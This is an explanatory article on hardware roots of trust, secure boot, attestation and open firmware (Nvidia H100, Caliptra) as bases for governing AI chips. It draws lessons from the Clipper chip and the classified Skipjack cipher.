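# Open-source roots of trust and auditable firmware for governing AI chips

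## What a hardware root of trust is and who has to trust it

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that people trust without verifying it. It checks or measures everything the chip loads afterwards. The best-known example is the Trusted Platform Module, a standard security component for computers, which the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* describes as the ancestor of many later designs. A glossary entry from the US standards agency, NIST's *roots of trust*, defines the term as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The international standard quoted in an Estonian security glossary, AKIT's *root of trust*, requires the component to always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

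Researchers and legislators now want to base rules for artificial intelligence on such components. Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, or AI chips. These are costly physical objects made by a handful of firms, so a government can count and restrict them in ways it cannot restrict data or algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several mechanisms that a chip could carry. A location check would let a regulator confirm that a chip has not ended up in a country under export controls. A usage report would be a signed count of the computation the chip had performed. A licence would unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another licence.

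The location check is the closest of these to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In mid-November it was still pending as one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called its tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking (relayed in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Usage reports are further off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms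 for readiness and put on-chip metering of computation among those that still need research and development.

### From power-on to a signed report

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's control processors, beneath the operating system and anything the user installs. The article *Open Source Firmware* points out that on ordinary computers the most privileged code is also the least visible. The same is true of AI chips. Nvidia keeps most of the firmware of its H100, a data-centre AI chip, closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct the chip's start-up sequence by instrumenting the open parts of Nvidia's driver and comparing the results with the company's patents and talks.

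When an H100 powers on, the first code it runs is the ROM of a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor. The manufacturer builds this code into the silicon and nobody can replace it afterwards, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip. The ROM's main job is to check the digital signature on the next piece of code before allowing it to run.

In a signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key and shares a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The chip also needs a fixed record of which public key to trust, since an attacker could otherwise supply their own key along with the file. A valid signature shows where the code came from, but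 not whether it is safe or does what the signer claims.

Secure boot is a chain of such checks, in which each stage runs only if its signature is valid. On the H100 it goes roughly as follows:

1. The ROM checks the security processor's own firmware. On some boards a separate chip in front of the processor checks it as well.
2. The driver on the host computer places two further firmware files in ordinary memory and sends the security processor the address, hash, public key and signature of the first.
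3. The security processor copies that first file, verifies the signature and lets it run.
4. The first file copies the second, much larger one into the chip's memory, verifies it in turn and starts it on the processor that manages the whole chip.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, runs its ROM first, then the first replaceable code, then the main firmware, according to a security review by NCC Group (2023) for Microsoft. Whoever controls the private keys used to sign the replaceable code and firmware is the signing authority. On the H100 that is Nvidia, which signs the firmware files that the driver supplies, so the chip refuses any version that its owner has written or altered.

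An old firmware release's signature stays valid even if the release has a security hole, so an attacker could load that release on purpose. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the chip that only goes up. Each release carries a number, and the chip refuses any release whose number is below the counter. The counter also stops an owner from returning to an older release that they had examined and preferred.

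Attestation gives a remote party a signed statement of which firmware and settings the chip is running. During manufacture, each H100 receives a unique secret, burned into fuses that only one of its internal processors can read. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports. Each report holds 64 records, each with a hash of a measured component. A verifier first follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any has been revoked. It then fetches a list of expected hashes, also from Nvidia, and compares them with those in the report.

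In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, the chip is the attester, the verifier checks the chip's evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Nearly everything the relying party learns about an Nvidia chip depends on trusting Nvidia. A passing report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia lists as its own, but not what that firmware does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two internal processors produces the report, because an Nvidia talk points to one and the patents to the other.

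Governance firmware reports on or limits a chip's use to enforce a law, licence or agreement. It would reuse all of these parts. O'Gara and colleagues describe a location check in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its answer with its private key, and each server times the reply. The delays from several servers narrow down where the chip can be. A usage report needs a meter, such as a clock-cycle counter, and a key to sign the reading. Checking a licence is similar to secure boot, because the chip verifies the licence provider's signature before it goes on working. Each licence names one chip, so the owner cannot use it on other chips, and carries a serial number. As in rollback protection, the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used.

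### Two opposed fears

Security engineers mostly design chips to protect the user against outsiders. For a regulator, the likely attacker is the user, who has physical possession of the chip and can spend years attacking it. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a different threat model and doubt that components built for the usual one will withstand such an attacker. For instance, an owner who can read the private key out of a chip can load it into a second device and leave that device in an approved country to answer the location servers while the real chip runs elsewhere.

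How much protection a chip needs depends on its owner. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a "covert adversary", a company or state that would break a rule on AI training only if it could still appear compliant. Against such an owner, it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find. Ansari also argues for this standard, using nuclear inspection as the model. An owner who does not mind being caught is harder to stop, and present chips do not offer enough protection. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for the H100's protected mode that covers an attacker who controls the host machine and the cables, but not one who opens the package and probes the silicon.

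The owner fears that the rule-maker or the vendor will use the mechanism to spy on him or to switch the chip off. A usage report may give away trade secrets, and for a military user even the amount of computation may be sensitive. O'Gara and colleagues add that even if the regulator is honest, a channel through which an agency can restrict chips is an attractive target for anyone able to break into the agency. Missing documentation feeds these suspicions. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with the protected mode switched on, almost all returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what all of them are for. Without that documentation, outsiders can't check a denial that the chip has a backdoor, though the unexplained fields are not evidence of one.

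Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill of that name, replies that the Act forbids all of these. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, so a vendor could presumably still add one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would also have the Commerce Department assess further mechanisms, including workload checks, slowed performance and a kill switch. Both descriptions of the bill can be true. Some proposals go further. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, suggests that governments could require new AI chips to attest their location in order to function.

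Measures that reassure the regulator tend to worry the chip's owner, and vice versa. A sealed enclosure and an unreadable key prevent the owner from tampering with the root of trust, but also from inspecting it. An owner who can replace the firmware has less to fear from the vendor, but the regulator can no longer rely on the reports. Publishing the design might reassure the owner without making it possible to cheat, depending on what has to stay secret.

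### Secret keys and public designs

August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, answered that question for military ciphers in 1883. His article *La Cryptographie Militaire* lists six conditions for a good system. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that it "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". By secrecy Kerckhoffs meant keeping the material part of the system secret, which included the tables, code dictionaries and machines. He treated the key separately, and his third condition was that correspondents could change it easily. He reasoned that an army that depends on a secret code dictionary has to give copies to many people, and the enemy will sooner or later capture one, so only the highest commanders can safely use it.

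Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Petitcolas concludes more generally from Kerckhoffs's second and third conditions that a system should have few secrets, and that they should be easy to replace, because each one is a place where the system can break.

For an AI chip, the signing authority's private key and the private key inside each chip must stay secret. Neither appears in the circuit design or the firmware source, so a company can publish the design and source without revealing its keys. If publishing them would let an owner forge reports, the mechanism was relying on a secret design, which a determined owner could recover by taking chips apart. In the 1990s, the US government instead kept Skipjack, the cipher in its Clipper chip, classified. However, a stolen key can be difficult to replace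 on an AI chip. The identity secret in an H100 is permanent, so once an attacker has extracted it, the only remedy is to stop accepting that chip's certificate.

The principle also has a limit that matters more for chips than it did for ciphers. An officer could carry out a published cipher with pencil and paper and know that he was using the published system, but the buyer of a chip receives a finished object and an assurance that it follows the published design.

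### The chain from specification to running chip

A sceptic has to check every step between the design and the finished chip. The foundry in the table is a factory that makes chips to another company's design.

| Link | What publishing shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the written account of what the chip should do | The intended behaviour, including any reporting or shut-off function | That anyone built the chip this way |
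| RTL (register-transfer level): the source code of the circuit | How the logic works, so that outsiders can simulate it and look for flaws | That the maker used this version |
| Netlist: the logic gates and connections that software derives from the RTL | Whether the gates match the RTL, if outsiders run the comparison | That the layout follows this netlist |
| Layout: the shapes on every layer of the chip | Whether the drawn circuit matches the netlist | That the masks carry these shapes |
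| Masks: the plates from which the foundry prints the layers | The patterns that the foundry should print | That the foundry used these plates and no others |
| Wafer: the silicon disc with many copies of the circuit | Only images and test data from samples | The state of the copies that nobody examined |
| Packaged chip: one copy, cut out and enclosed | Serial numbers and test records | That the chip in the buyer's hands is the one in the records |
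| Keys loaded at the factory | The public keys that belong in the chip | That nobody kept a copy of a private key or added another public one |
| Firmware source | What the code does, what it reports and to whom | That the shipped file came from this source |
| Firmware file | The exact bits on offer | That a particular chip runs them |
| Update | The releases that the signing authority has announced | That it has signed no other release, or will not sign one tomorrow |

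Every link in the chain before the masks is a file, and two people with copies of it can compare them bit by bit. From the masks to the packaged chip, the links are physical objects, which someone would have to examine under a microscope, often destroying the sample. Someone could add a hardware trojan, a hidden and malicious change to a circuit, at this stage without changing any published document. The ROM's source is as easy to read as any other firmware source, but the code itself is part of the silicon, so a reader has to trust that the two match.

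Outsiders can check firmware more thoroughly than silicon because firmware is a file. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source gives everyone the same file bit for bit, they can confirm that the shipped file came from the published source. A transparency log makes it harder to slip a special version to one customer, because it lists releases publicly and its operator cannot alter it unnoticed if others monitor it. Attestation can then link the file to a particular chip, but it is only as trustworthy as the chip's factory keys and silicon. A malicious circuit could sign the expected hashes while running something else.

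A vendor can publish only part of the chain. Nvidia has opened parts of its driver and its attestation tools, which run outside the chip, but has left most of the H100's protected mode closed. The CHIPS Alliance, the group behind the Caliptra project, says the project publishes its reference RTL and firmware code. A company that builds Caliptra into a processor still has to turn that RTL into a layout, send it to a foundry and load the keys.

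## The Clipper chip and its classified cipher, 1993 to 1998

The Clipper chip, announced by President Clinton in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls but gave US law-enforcement agencies a way to decrypt them. This is an example of exceptional access, a built-in way for an authority to get into a system without the user's cooperation. The government was open about this access but kept the chip's cipher, Skipjack, classified for five years before publishing it.

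The plan grew out of a small box that AT&T had finished testing in 1992, which plugged into an ordinary telephone and scrambled calls using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's public cipher at the time. Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, sent the National Security Council a briefing that proposed that the government buy 9,000 of the boxes for about $9 million, fitted with a new chip from the National Security Agency (NSA). The chip was much harder to break than DES but still let agencies listen in. The FBI wanted the method to be flawless and also to create "a strong perception that it is faultless".

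### How the escrow worked

Skipjack is a block cipher that encrypts 64 bits of data at a time, using an 80-bit key and 32 rounds of scrambling. DES keys had only 56 bits. Both telephones needed the same key, called the session key, which was new for each call.

Anyone who wanted to listen to a call therefore needed its session key. In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the keys that decrypt users' data. Clipper's escrow agents did not store session keys, which would have meant a delivery for every call. They stored one permanent key for each chip, the unit key, which could unlock the session key of any call that the chip encrypted. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the federal standard for such devices, and Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, describe the sequence:

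1. At the start of a call, the chip encrypts the session key under its own unit key.
2. The chip adds its identification number and a check pattern meant to reveal any alteration. It encrypts the whole bundle under the family key, which is the same in every chip of a family. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which travels with the encrypted call.
3. An agency with legal authority for a wiretap intercepts the call and runs the LEAF through a special decoder. This gives it the chip's number and the session key, still encrypted under the unit key.
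4. The agency sends the number to two escrow agents, who each hold one component of that chip's unit key and release it on proof of legal authority.
5. The agency combines the two components into the unit key, decrypts the session key and then decrypts the call.

The split was meant to stop either agent from decrypting calls alone, but it protected the keys only after the agents received their components. Under the FBI's plan, two parties would each generate a random number on a laptop and carry it on a floppy disk to a single workstation in a guarded room at Mykotronx, the chip's designer. The workstation would combine the two numbers and use the result to generate a key for every chip, so during that session one machine would hold everything needed to derive the keys.

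Members of the public noticed such weak points, and NIST answered their comments one by one in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). It conceded that two-party control had not been among the chip's original design criteria, so administrative rules would have to provide it. An industry organisation warned that if a single unit key were disclosed, anyone who had it could decrypt every call its chip had ever encrypted or ever would. NIST replied that future designs could include technical controls against this.

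### Why the cipher stayed secret

NIST said Skipjack was classified to prevent anyone from producing devices that used it without escrow. The government did not argue that publication would make the cipher easier to break. A manufacturer with the specification could have given customers the NSA's encryption without escrow by building a telephone that encrypted exactly as Clipper did and worked with genuine Clipper telephones, but sent no usable LEAF.

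Brickell and colleagues, five outside experts whom the government had allowed to study the cipher, gave the same reason for its secrecy and added a second. Skipjack used design techniques from ciphers that protected classified information, and the NSA did not want foreign analysts to learn them. The five also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, and they assumed in their estimates that an attacker would know how it worked. Skipjack therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle as a cipher, and keeping it secret helped enforcement more than it strengthened the cipher.

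Keeping the cipher secret required special hardware. Several commenters asked for a software version, which would have been cheaper and more useful, but NIST answered that software was too easy to change. It required chips that resisted reverse engineering. It estimated that one current model would resist a specialised laboratory for one to four years if the laboratory spent $1 million to $4 million, which a foreign intelligence service could easily have afforded.

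In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T without access to the cipher, showed that the access field did not reliably bind users to escrow. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had known users could nullify the field, and had accepted this because doing so took substantial time and trouble. It added that anyone bent on avoiding a wiretap would more likely buy a device without escrow, or encrypt the call a second time with another device. That was a reasonable defence of the design, but it weakened the case for classifying the cipher. If people with something to hide had easier ways to avoid a wiretap, secrecy blocked only one of several routes, and it prevented an open examination.

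### A review by invitation

Many people suspected that Skipjack contained a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness known only to its designers. To reassure them, NIST invited 11 experts to examine the cipher, Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. The experts had to obtain security clearances and speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Maher was then working on fitting the chip into AT&T's telephone device.

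The panel met for three days in June 1993 and three in July, and issued its report on 28 July, a little over five weeks after the first meeting. The cipher's designer explained every feature to the members, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of its people had tried to break the cipher. Between meetings the members worked separately. Denning ran statistical tests, which NSA staff helped to program, on a supercomputer at the NSA. She also looked for weaknesses to differential cryptanalysis, a method that traces how a difference between two inputs affects the outputs. Kent compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew.

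They first concluded that if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack by brute force (trying every key) would cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES did in 1993. Skipjack's 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰ possible values, 2²⁴ times as many as a DES key, so making up the difference would take 24 halvings, or 36 years. Anyone could check this argument, because it depends only on the length of the key.

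The second conclusion was that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, an attack much faster than brute force, but outsiders could not check this. Brickell and colleagues wrote that a full evaluation would have taken many man-years, so they had concentrated on reviewing the NSA's design and evaluation process and had run some tests of their own. Their assurance therefore rested largely on what the NSA had told them about its work.

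Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold a competing encryption product, told the press that the review would have limited value because there were "a million other places" to intercept messages, for example by tampering with the hardware. The panel itself called Skipjack one component of a large system and left the escrow arrangements, which were still being designed, to a later report. The unsigned *Re: technical review of the Slipjack algorithm* (1993) asked whether any of the reviewers was a cryptanalyst, someone practised in breaking ciphers rather than building them. NIST opened the standard to public comment two days after the date of the panel's report, and 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals still objected to the secret cipher.

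### What public analysis found

On 23 June 1998, the Department of Defense announced in *Encryption Formulas Declassified* that the NSA had declassified Skipjack and a companion algorithm for exchanging keys. This would let companies make software and smartcards compatible with Fortezza, a plug-in security card for military messages that also used Skipjack.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) gave a less flattering account in his newsletter. He wrote that the military's messaging system accepted only Fortezza's algorithms, and that the NSA, for reasons he could only guess at, could not install the cards and card readers fast enough. It had to either turn encryption off or put the classified algorithms into software, at which point it "might as well declassify" them. On either account, the NSA published the cipher because it needed a software version, not because Clipper's critics had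 persuaded it.

Outside cryptographers began analysing Skipjack immediately. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) dates its first observations to 25 June, a day after the cipher's description appeared on NIST's website and after only several hours of analysis. Researchers usually begin with versions of a cipher that have fewer rounds, because the number of rounds they can break indicates the full version's security margin. The strongest result was an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, described in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005), an extended version of a 1999 conference paper.

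The attack starts from a contradiction in the middle of the cipher. Skipjack splits each 64-bit block into four 16-bit words. If two blocks enter round 5 differing only in the second word, their fourth words must be identical twelve rounds later, whatever the key. If the same two blocks leave round 28 differing only in the first word, their fourth words must have differed at that same point, twelve rounds earlier. Both cannot be true, so no key can turn the first pattern into the second.

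An attacker can use this to eliminate keys. He obtains the encryptions of 2⁴¹ inputs of his choice and picks out about 2⁴⁹ promising pairs. For each pair, he eliminates the roughly 2³² keys that would have produced the impossible pattern. Some keys are eliminated more than once, so about an eighth of the 2⁸⁰ keys remain, and he tries these one at a time. The total work is about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, which is a quarter of the work of brute force but still far beyond practical use. On the full 32-round cipher, the method is slower than trying every key, because each pair rules out only about 2¹⁶ keys and takes at least 2³² steps to analyse.

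Skipjack contains 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits. When Biham and colleagues removed three of these operations, they could break all 32 rounds with 500 chosen inputs, in a few seconds on a personal computer. Schneier thought the design seemed sound but "very fragile". A second team reported attacks on up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 another researcher found errors in several of those attacks. Other researchers could not correct the panel's 1993 tests in the same way, because they did not have the cipher and so could not repeat the tests.

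The five reviewers had been right about Skipjack. Public analysis found no trapdoor and no shortcut against the full cipher. It also showed that a shortcut worked if a single round was removed, which the panel had not reported. A sceptic in 1993 who took the secrecy as a sign of a weak cipher would have been wrong, but could not have found that out for another five years.

### Buyers at home and abroad

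Clipper had already failed by then. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* lists initial prices of $16 for a blank chip and $26 for a programmed one, and describes the project as defunct by 1996. AT&T's telephone device cost over $1,000 even in quantity. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photograph caption about the surviving hardware, the government was the device's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. The caption attributes the failure to both the escrow and the price, so we cannot infer from it how many buyers the secret cipher alone put off. Use of the standard was voluntary, and people who disliked it did not buy. The government had expected to spend about $14 million to set up the escrow system and $16 million a year to run it.

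Secrecy was a more direct obstacle abroad. The classification barred foreign nationals from seeing the cipher, even in a review by invitation. One US government organisation, two industry organisations and seven individuals told NIST that other countries would not accept a technology whose algorithm they did not know. Some evidence supports them. In a mailing-list post, *Re: NSA Declassifies Algos*, Gutmann (1998) wrote that the Australian government had been "all set" to adopt Fortezza cards until its signals-intelligence agency refused to approve an unknown algorithm, and that it then went to a local supplier. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, a close ally with its own expert codebreakers turned down a sound cipher because it could not examine it.

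### Does the case for secrecy apply to AI chips?

NIST's argument depended on ciphers being easy to copy. Anyone with a full description of Skipjack can run it on an ordinary computer, so publishing it in 1993 would have let a competent programmer write equally strong encryption without escrow.

The circuits and firmware that would meter, locate or license an AI chip differ from Clipper's cipher. The owner wants the chip for its computing power, and the governance block adds none. Someone who downloads the block's RTL still needs a design for the rest of the processor and a foundry able to make it, which only a handful of firms have. A state with its own advanced foundries could leave the block out whether or not anyone had published it.

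The escrow-free telephone is more like a genuine AI chip whose owner runs governance firmware with the limits removed. Published source code would make that firmware easy to write, but a chip with working secure boot would reject it because it is unsigned.

Publication can show an attacker where to look for mistakes, but secrecy would only delay an owner who has years to take the chip apart.

A company that distrusted Clipper could choose another encryption product, but a buyer of advanced AI chips has few other suppliers. This makes a mandate easier to enforce, but it also gives the buyer more reason to demand evidence about what is inside the chips.

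### Which objections openness could have met

NIST sorted and counted the public comments on Clipper, so we can see which complaints publishing the cipher would have answered. The counts do not represent public opinion, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, and most repeated its points.

| Objection | Industry organisations | Individuals | Would publication have met it? |
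|---|---|---|---|
| The cipher is secret | 15 | 193 | Yes, as far as flaws in the cipher go |
| NIST has not announced the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 | Yes, by publishing the procedures and the agents' names; the cipher could have stayed secret |
| The escrow system may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | No |
| The standard may be a first step towards banning other encryption | 5 | 200 | No; this called for a political guarantee |

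With Skipjack's specification, an owner could have fed a Clipper chip a known key and some data and compared the output with the correct ciphertext. A match would have shown only that the chip ran Skipjack properly on those inputs. The chip also contained classified control software, and a circuit that leaked keys only under some rare condition would have passed the test. Publishing the cipher would therefore not have resolved Bidzos's complaint about tampered hardware.

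The government never hid its own access. Gomes reported that NIST had always maintained that a trapdoor would be superfluous, because agencies could get the keys with a court order. Some commenters objected to this because they did not believe the government could act as an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that this was a policy question, separate from the technical standard, and that the Attorney General would choose the agents. Publishing the full design would not have changed which two agents held the keys. Nvidia has since cited Clipper as a warning against building controls into chips, and the objection about who holds the keys now applies to the signing keys that determine which firmware a chip will run.

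## Caliptra, an open root of trust inside data-centre chips

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can copy into their own processors. Its developers publish the RTL, the ROM code and the firmware, so outsiders can examine all three without the invitation and security clearance that Clipper's reviewers needed. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and opened it to the public on 18 October 2022, according to a presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a conference on processor design. They intend it for most of the chips in a data centre, including AI chips, server processors and the chips in network cards and drives.

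### Who controls the project

The founders started the work within the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that shares designs for data-centre hardware. In OCP's announcement of Caliptra's launch, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich pointed to "a need for greater transparency and consistency of low-level hardware security". OCP still publishes the major versions of the specification, while the CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the code.

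In May 2023, the CHIPS Alliance (2023) adopted a charter that puts a technical advisory committee in charge of the project. Each company on the committee supplies one person for the circuit, one for the firmware and one with a vote. Technical discussions are open to the public, and anyone who signs a contributor agreement can propose a change, but only committee members can accept it. According to slides by the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the four founders are the only companies on the committee and major technical decisions need a three-quarters majority, so any three companies can outvote the fourth.

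A foreign buyer can read Caliptra's code and object to it in public, but four American companies decide what goes into it, and some of them make the AI chips that governments want to regulate. Anyone dissatisfied with their decisions can copy the design and change it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Version 1.0 of the specification came out in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025, followed by version 2.1. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) has announced talks for OCP's October 2026 summit on version 2.2, which lets a chip load its firmware over USB. Existing chips benefit only partly from new versions. According to the compatibility list on the project's home page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a chip with the 1.0 circuit and ROM can run the 1.2 firmware, but it keeps its 1.0 ROM permanently.

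### What happens at start-up

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* 2.1 specification describes two modes. In passive mode, the only one in the 1.x versions, the surrounding chip loads its own firmware and Caliptra records it. In subsystem mode, added in version 2.0, Caliptra also controls whether that firmware may run. The text still carries the draft number 0.1 and contains reminders to its editors, including one that the security effects of an optional boot step are still under analysis.

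Each chip's fuses hold a different 512-bit seed in scrambled form. At each cold start, Caliptra's circuitry unscrambles the seed, derives the device secret from it, uses that secret to produce the chip's identity key and then erases the secret. Firmware can never read the secret, and even the ROM can only use the identity key through the hardware, without reading it.

The key that unscrambles the seed may be the same in a class of chips, although the CHIPS Alliance prefers one derived from tiny physical differences between chips. The Alliance tells chip makers to treat any secret built into the RTL as having little value, because an attacker can extract it by taking one chip apart and "loss of one part is not going to trigger any alarms". Kerckhoffs reasoned the same way about captured code dictionaries.

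Next, the ROM receives a bundle with two programs, the first replaceable code and the main firmware. The bundle also has a table of contents with a hash of each program, a header with a hash of that table, and the public keys and signatures of the chip's manufacturer and its owner. The specification breaks the verification into 12 steps, which come down to these:

1. The ROM hashes the manufacturer's list of public keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses. It also confirms that nobody has revoked the key in use.
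2. It hashes the owner's public keys. If the owner has burned a hash into the fuses, the two must match.
3. It checks the manufacturer's signature and the owner's signature on the header.
4. It compares the table of contents with the hash in the header, and each program with its hash in the table.
5. It compares the release's security number with the rollback counter, unless someone has switched rollback protection off.

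If a check fails at a cold start, the firmware does not run.

### What each signature authorises

| | Manufacturer's signature | Owner's signature |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Both programs, the security number and the manufacturer's validity dates for the chip's certificates | The same, plus the owner's validity dates, which override the manufacturer's |
| What ties the key to the chip | A hash burned into the fuses at manufacture | A hash that the owner may burn into the fuses later |
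| What the signer can do | Block any release by not signing it | Block a release that the manufacturer has signed, but not run one that it has not signed |

The owner can therefore veto Caliptra's firmware, but only after burning the hash of its key into the chip's fuses. If those fuses are empty, the ROM accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware bundle, so whoever supplies the bundle can also choose the owner key. The chip's certificates record which owner key it accepted, so a remote verifier can still detect a substitution.

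The company that makes the chip signs the firmware. The CHIPS Alliance does not, and the signature check does not stop the manufacturer from signing a version that differs from the published one. The table of contents has a field that identifies the source version the manufacturer used to build each program, but the manufacturer fills in that field itself.

In passive mode the two signatures cover only Caliptra's own firmware. In subsystem mode Caliptra also receives a manifest, a file that lists the expected hashes of the firmware for the rest of the chip. It verifies the manifest using keys from its own firmware bundle, checks each firmware file against its listed hash and, if they match, raises a signal that permits the file to run. The manufacturer has to design the surrounding circuits to wait for this signal.

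### Measuring the rest of the chip

Each stage of the chip's start-up hashes the next piece of firmware before running it and sends the hash to Caliptra. Caliptra's ROM can hold eight of these hashes until the main firmware takes over. If the chip sends more than eight before then, it must turn attestation off until the next cold start, because the record would be incomplete.

Cloud companies also replace firmware while a machine is running, to avoid restarting it. Suppose a chip goes from version A to a flawed version B and then to version C. A snapshot would show only C, although B may have done damage in the meantime. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative register next to the snapshot and updates it by this rule:

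new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

Starting from 0, the three versions produce hash(hash(hash(0, A), B), C). If the chip had skipped B, the result would be different. Firmware can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so B can't erase the evidence that it ran. A verifier gets a log of the updates, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection because a false entry would produce the wrong value.

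Caliptra builds a chain of keys to sign the report. It derives each stage's key partly from a hash of that stage's code, so altered firmware gets a different key. The previous stage signs a certificate for that key, and the certificate lists the measurements. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with the last key in the chain to show that the report is new. The certificates also record whether debugging access is open. Opening it makes Caliptra replace its secrets with publicly known test values, so a chip in this state cannot pass for a normal one.

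This scheme works only if the measurements reach Caliptra unaltered. The CHIPS Alliance lists a chip sending Caliptra false measurements as a threat, but gives no countermeasure. Relying on Caliptra in passive mode therefore means trusting the manufacturer's own start-up code.

### The 2023 security review

NCC Group, a security consultancy, examined Caliptra's code on behalf of Microsoft in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first replaceable code and the main firmware. The RTL was not formally in scope, but the consultants read parts of it to understand the firmware and briefly checked the circuit that verifies elliptic-curve signatures.

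The consultants found a high-risk flaw in the ROM code that verifies firmware. A malicious surrounding chip could interfere with the hashing hardware so that Caliptra checked a clean file and then ran a different one. This could have bypassed the central check of secure boot, and nobody could have repaired the flaw in a finished chip. They also found several flaws in the component that manages keys and measurements for the rest of the chip. One let activity in one part of the chip affect the measurements reported for another, and one leaked sensitive values through timing differences. In October 2023 the consultants tested the fixes and found one more problem. By 13 October the developers had correctly fixed everything in the report, five months before version 1.0 of the specification.

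The developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Programmers can suspend some of its checks inside blocks marked "unsafe", and low-level code often needs these blocks to control hardware. Caliptra had hundreds of them, too many to review in the time available, so the consultants concentrated on the ones an attacker could reach from outside. They found only one memory-corruption problem, which had low impact, and praised the choice of Rust.

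The consultants were less satisfied with the defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock at the right moment to make it skip an instruction. Caliptra relied on software defences, using random delays and counters that detect a skipped function. These covered only parts of the ROM and did not protect reads from memory or fuses. Kisliakov and colleagues note that an attacker with the device in hand can keep trying, and recommend sensors in the silicon instead. This criticism matters more to a regulator than to a cloud company, because the regulator's likely attacker is the chip's owner.

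The consultants also had to work from an older version of a Trusted Computing Group standard that part of Caliptra implements, because the latest draft was available only to the group's members. Outsiders can still check much more of this review than of the Skipjack panel's, because the report describes each flaw and anyone can look up the code and judge the fix.

### Audits and tests since then

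NCC Group worked under OCP's SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which sets rules for independent reviews of data-centre firmware. Tetrel, a company that sells these reviews, describes three possible scopes on its page *Open Compute Project*. The narrowest covers attacks from outside the chip, the next adds attacks between components inside the device, and the widest adds physical attacks such as fault injection.

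The reviewer gives the manufacturer a long report, which the manufacturer may keep private. After the fixes, the reviewer can issue a short, digitally signed report, and the manufacturer decides whether and when to publish it. SAFE has no pass mark, so a buyer who reads that a product "completed SAFE" learns that a review took place but still needs its scope and findings.

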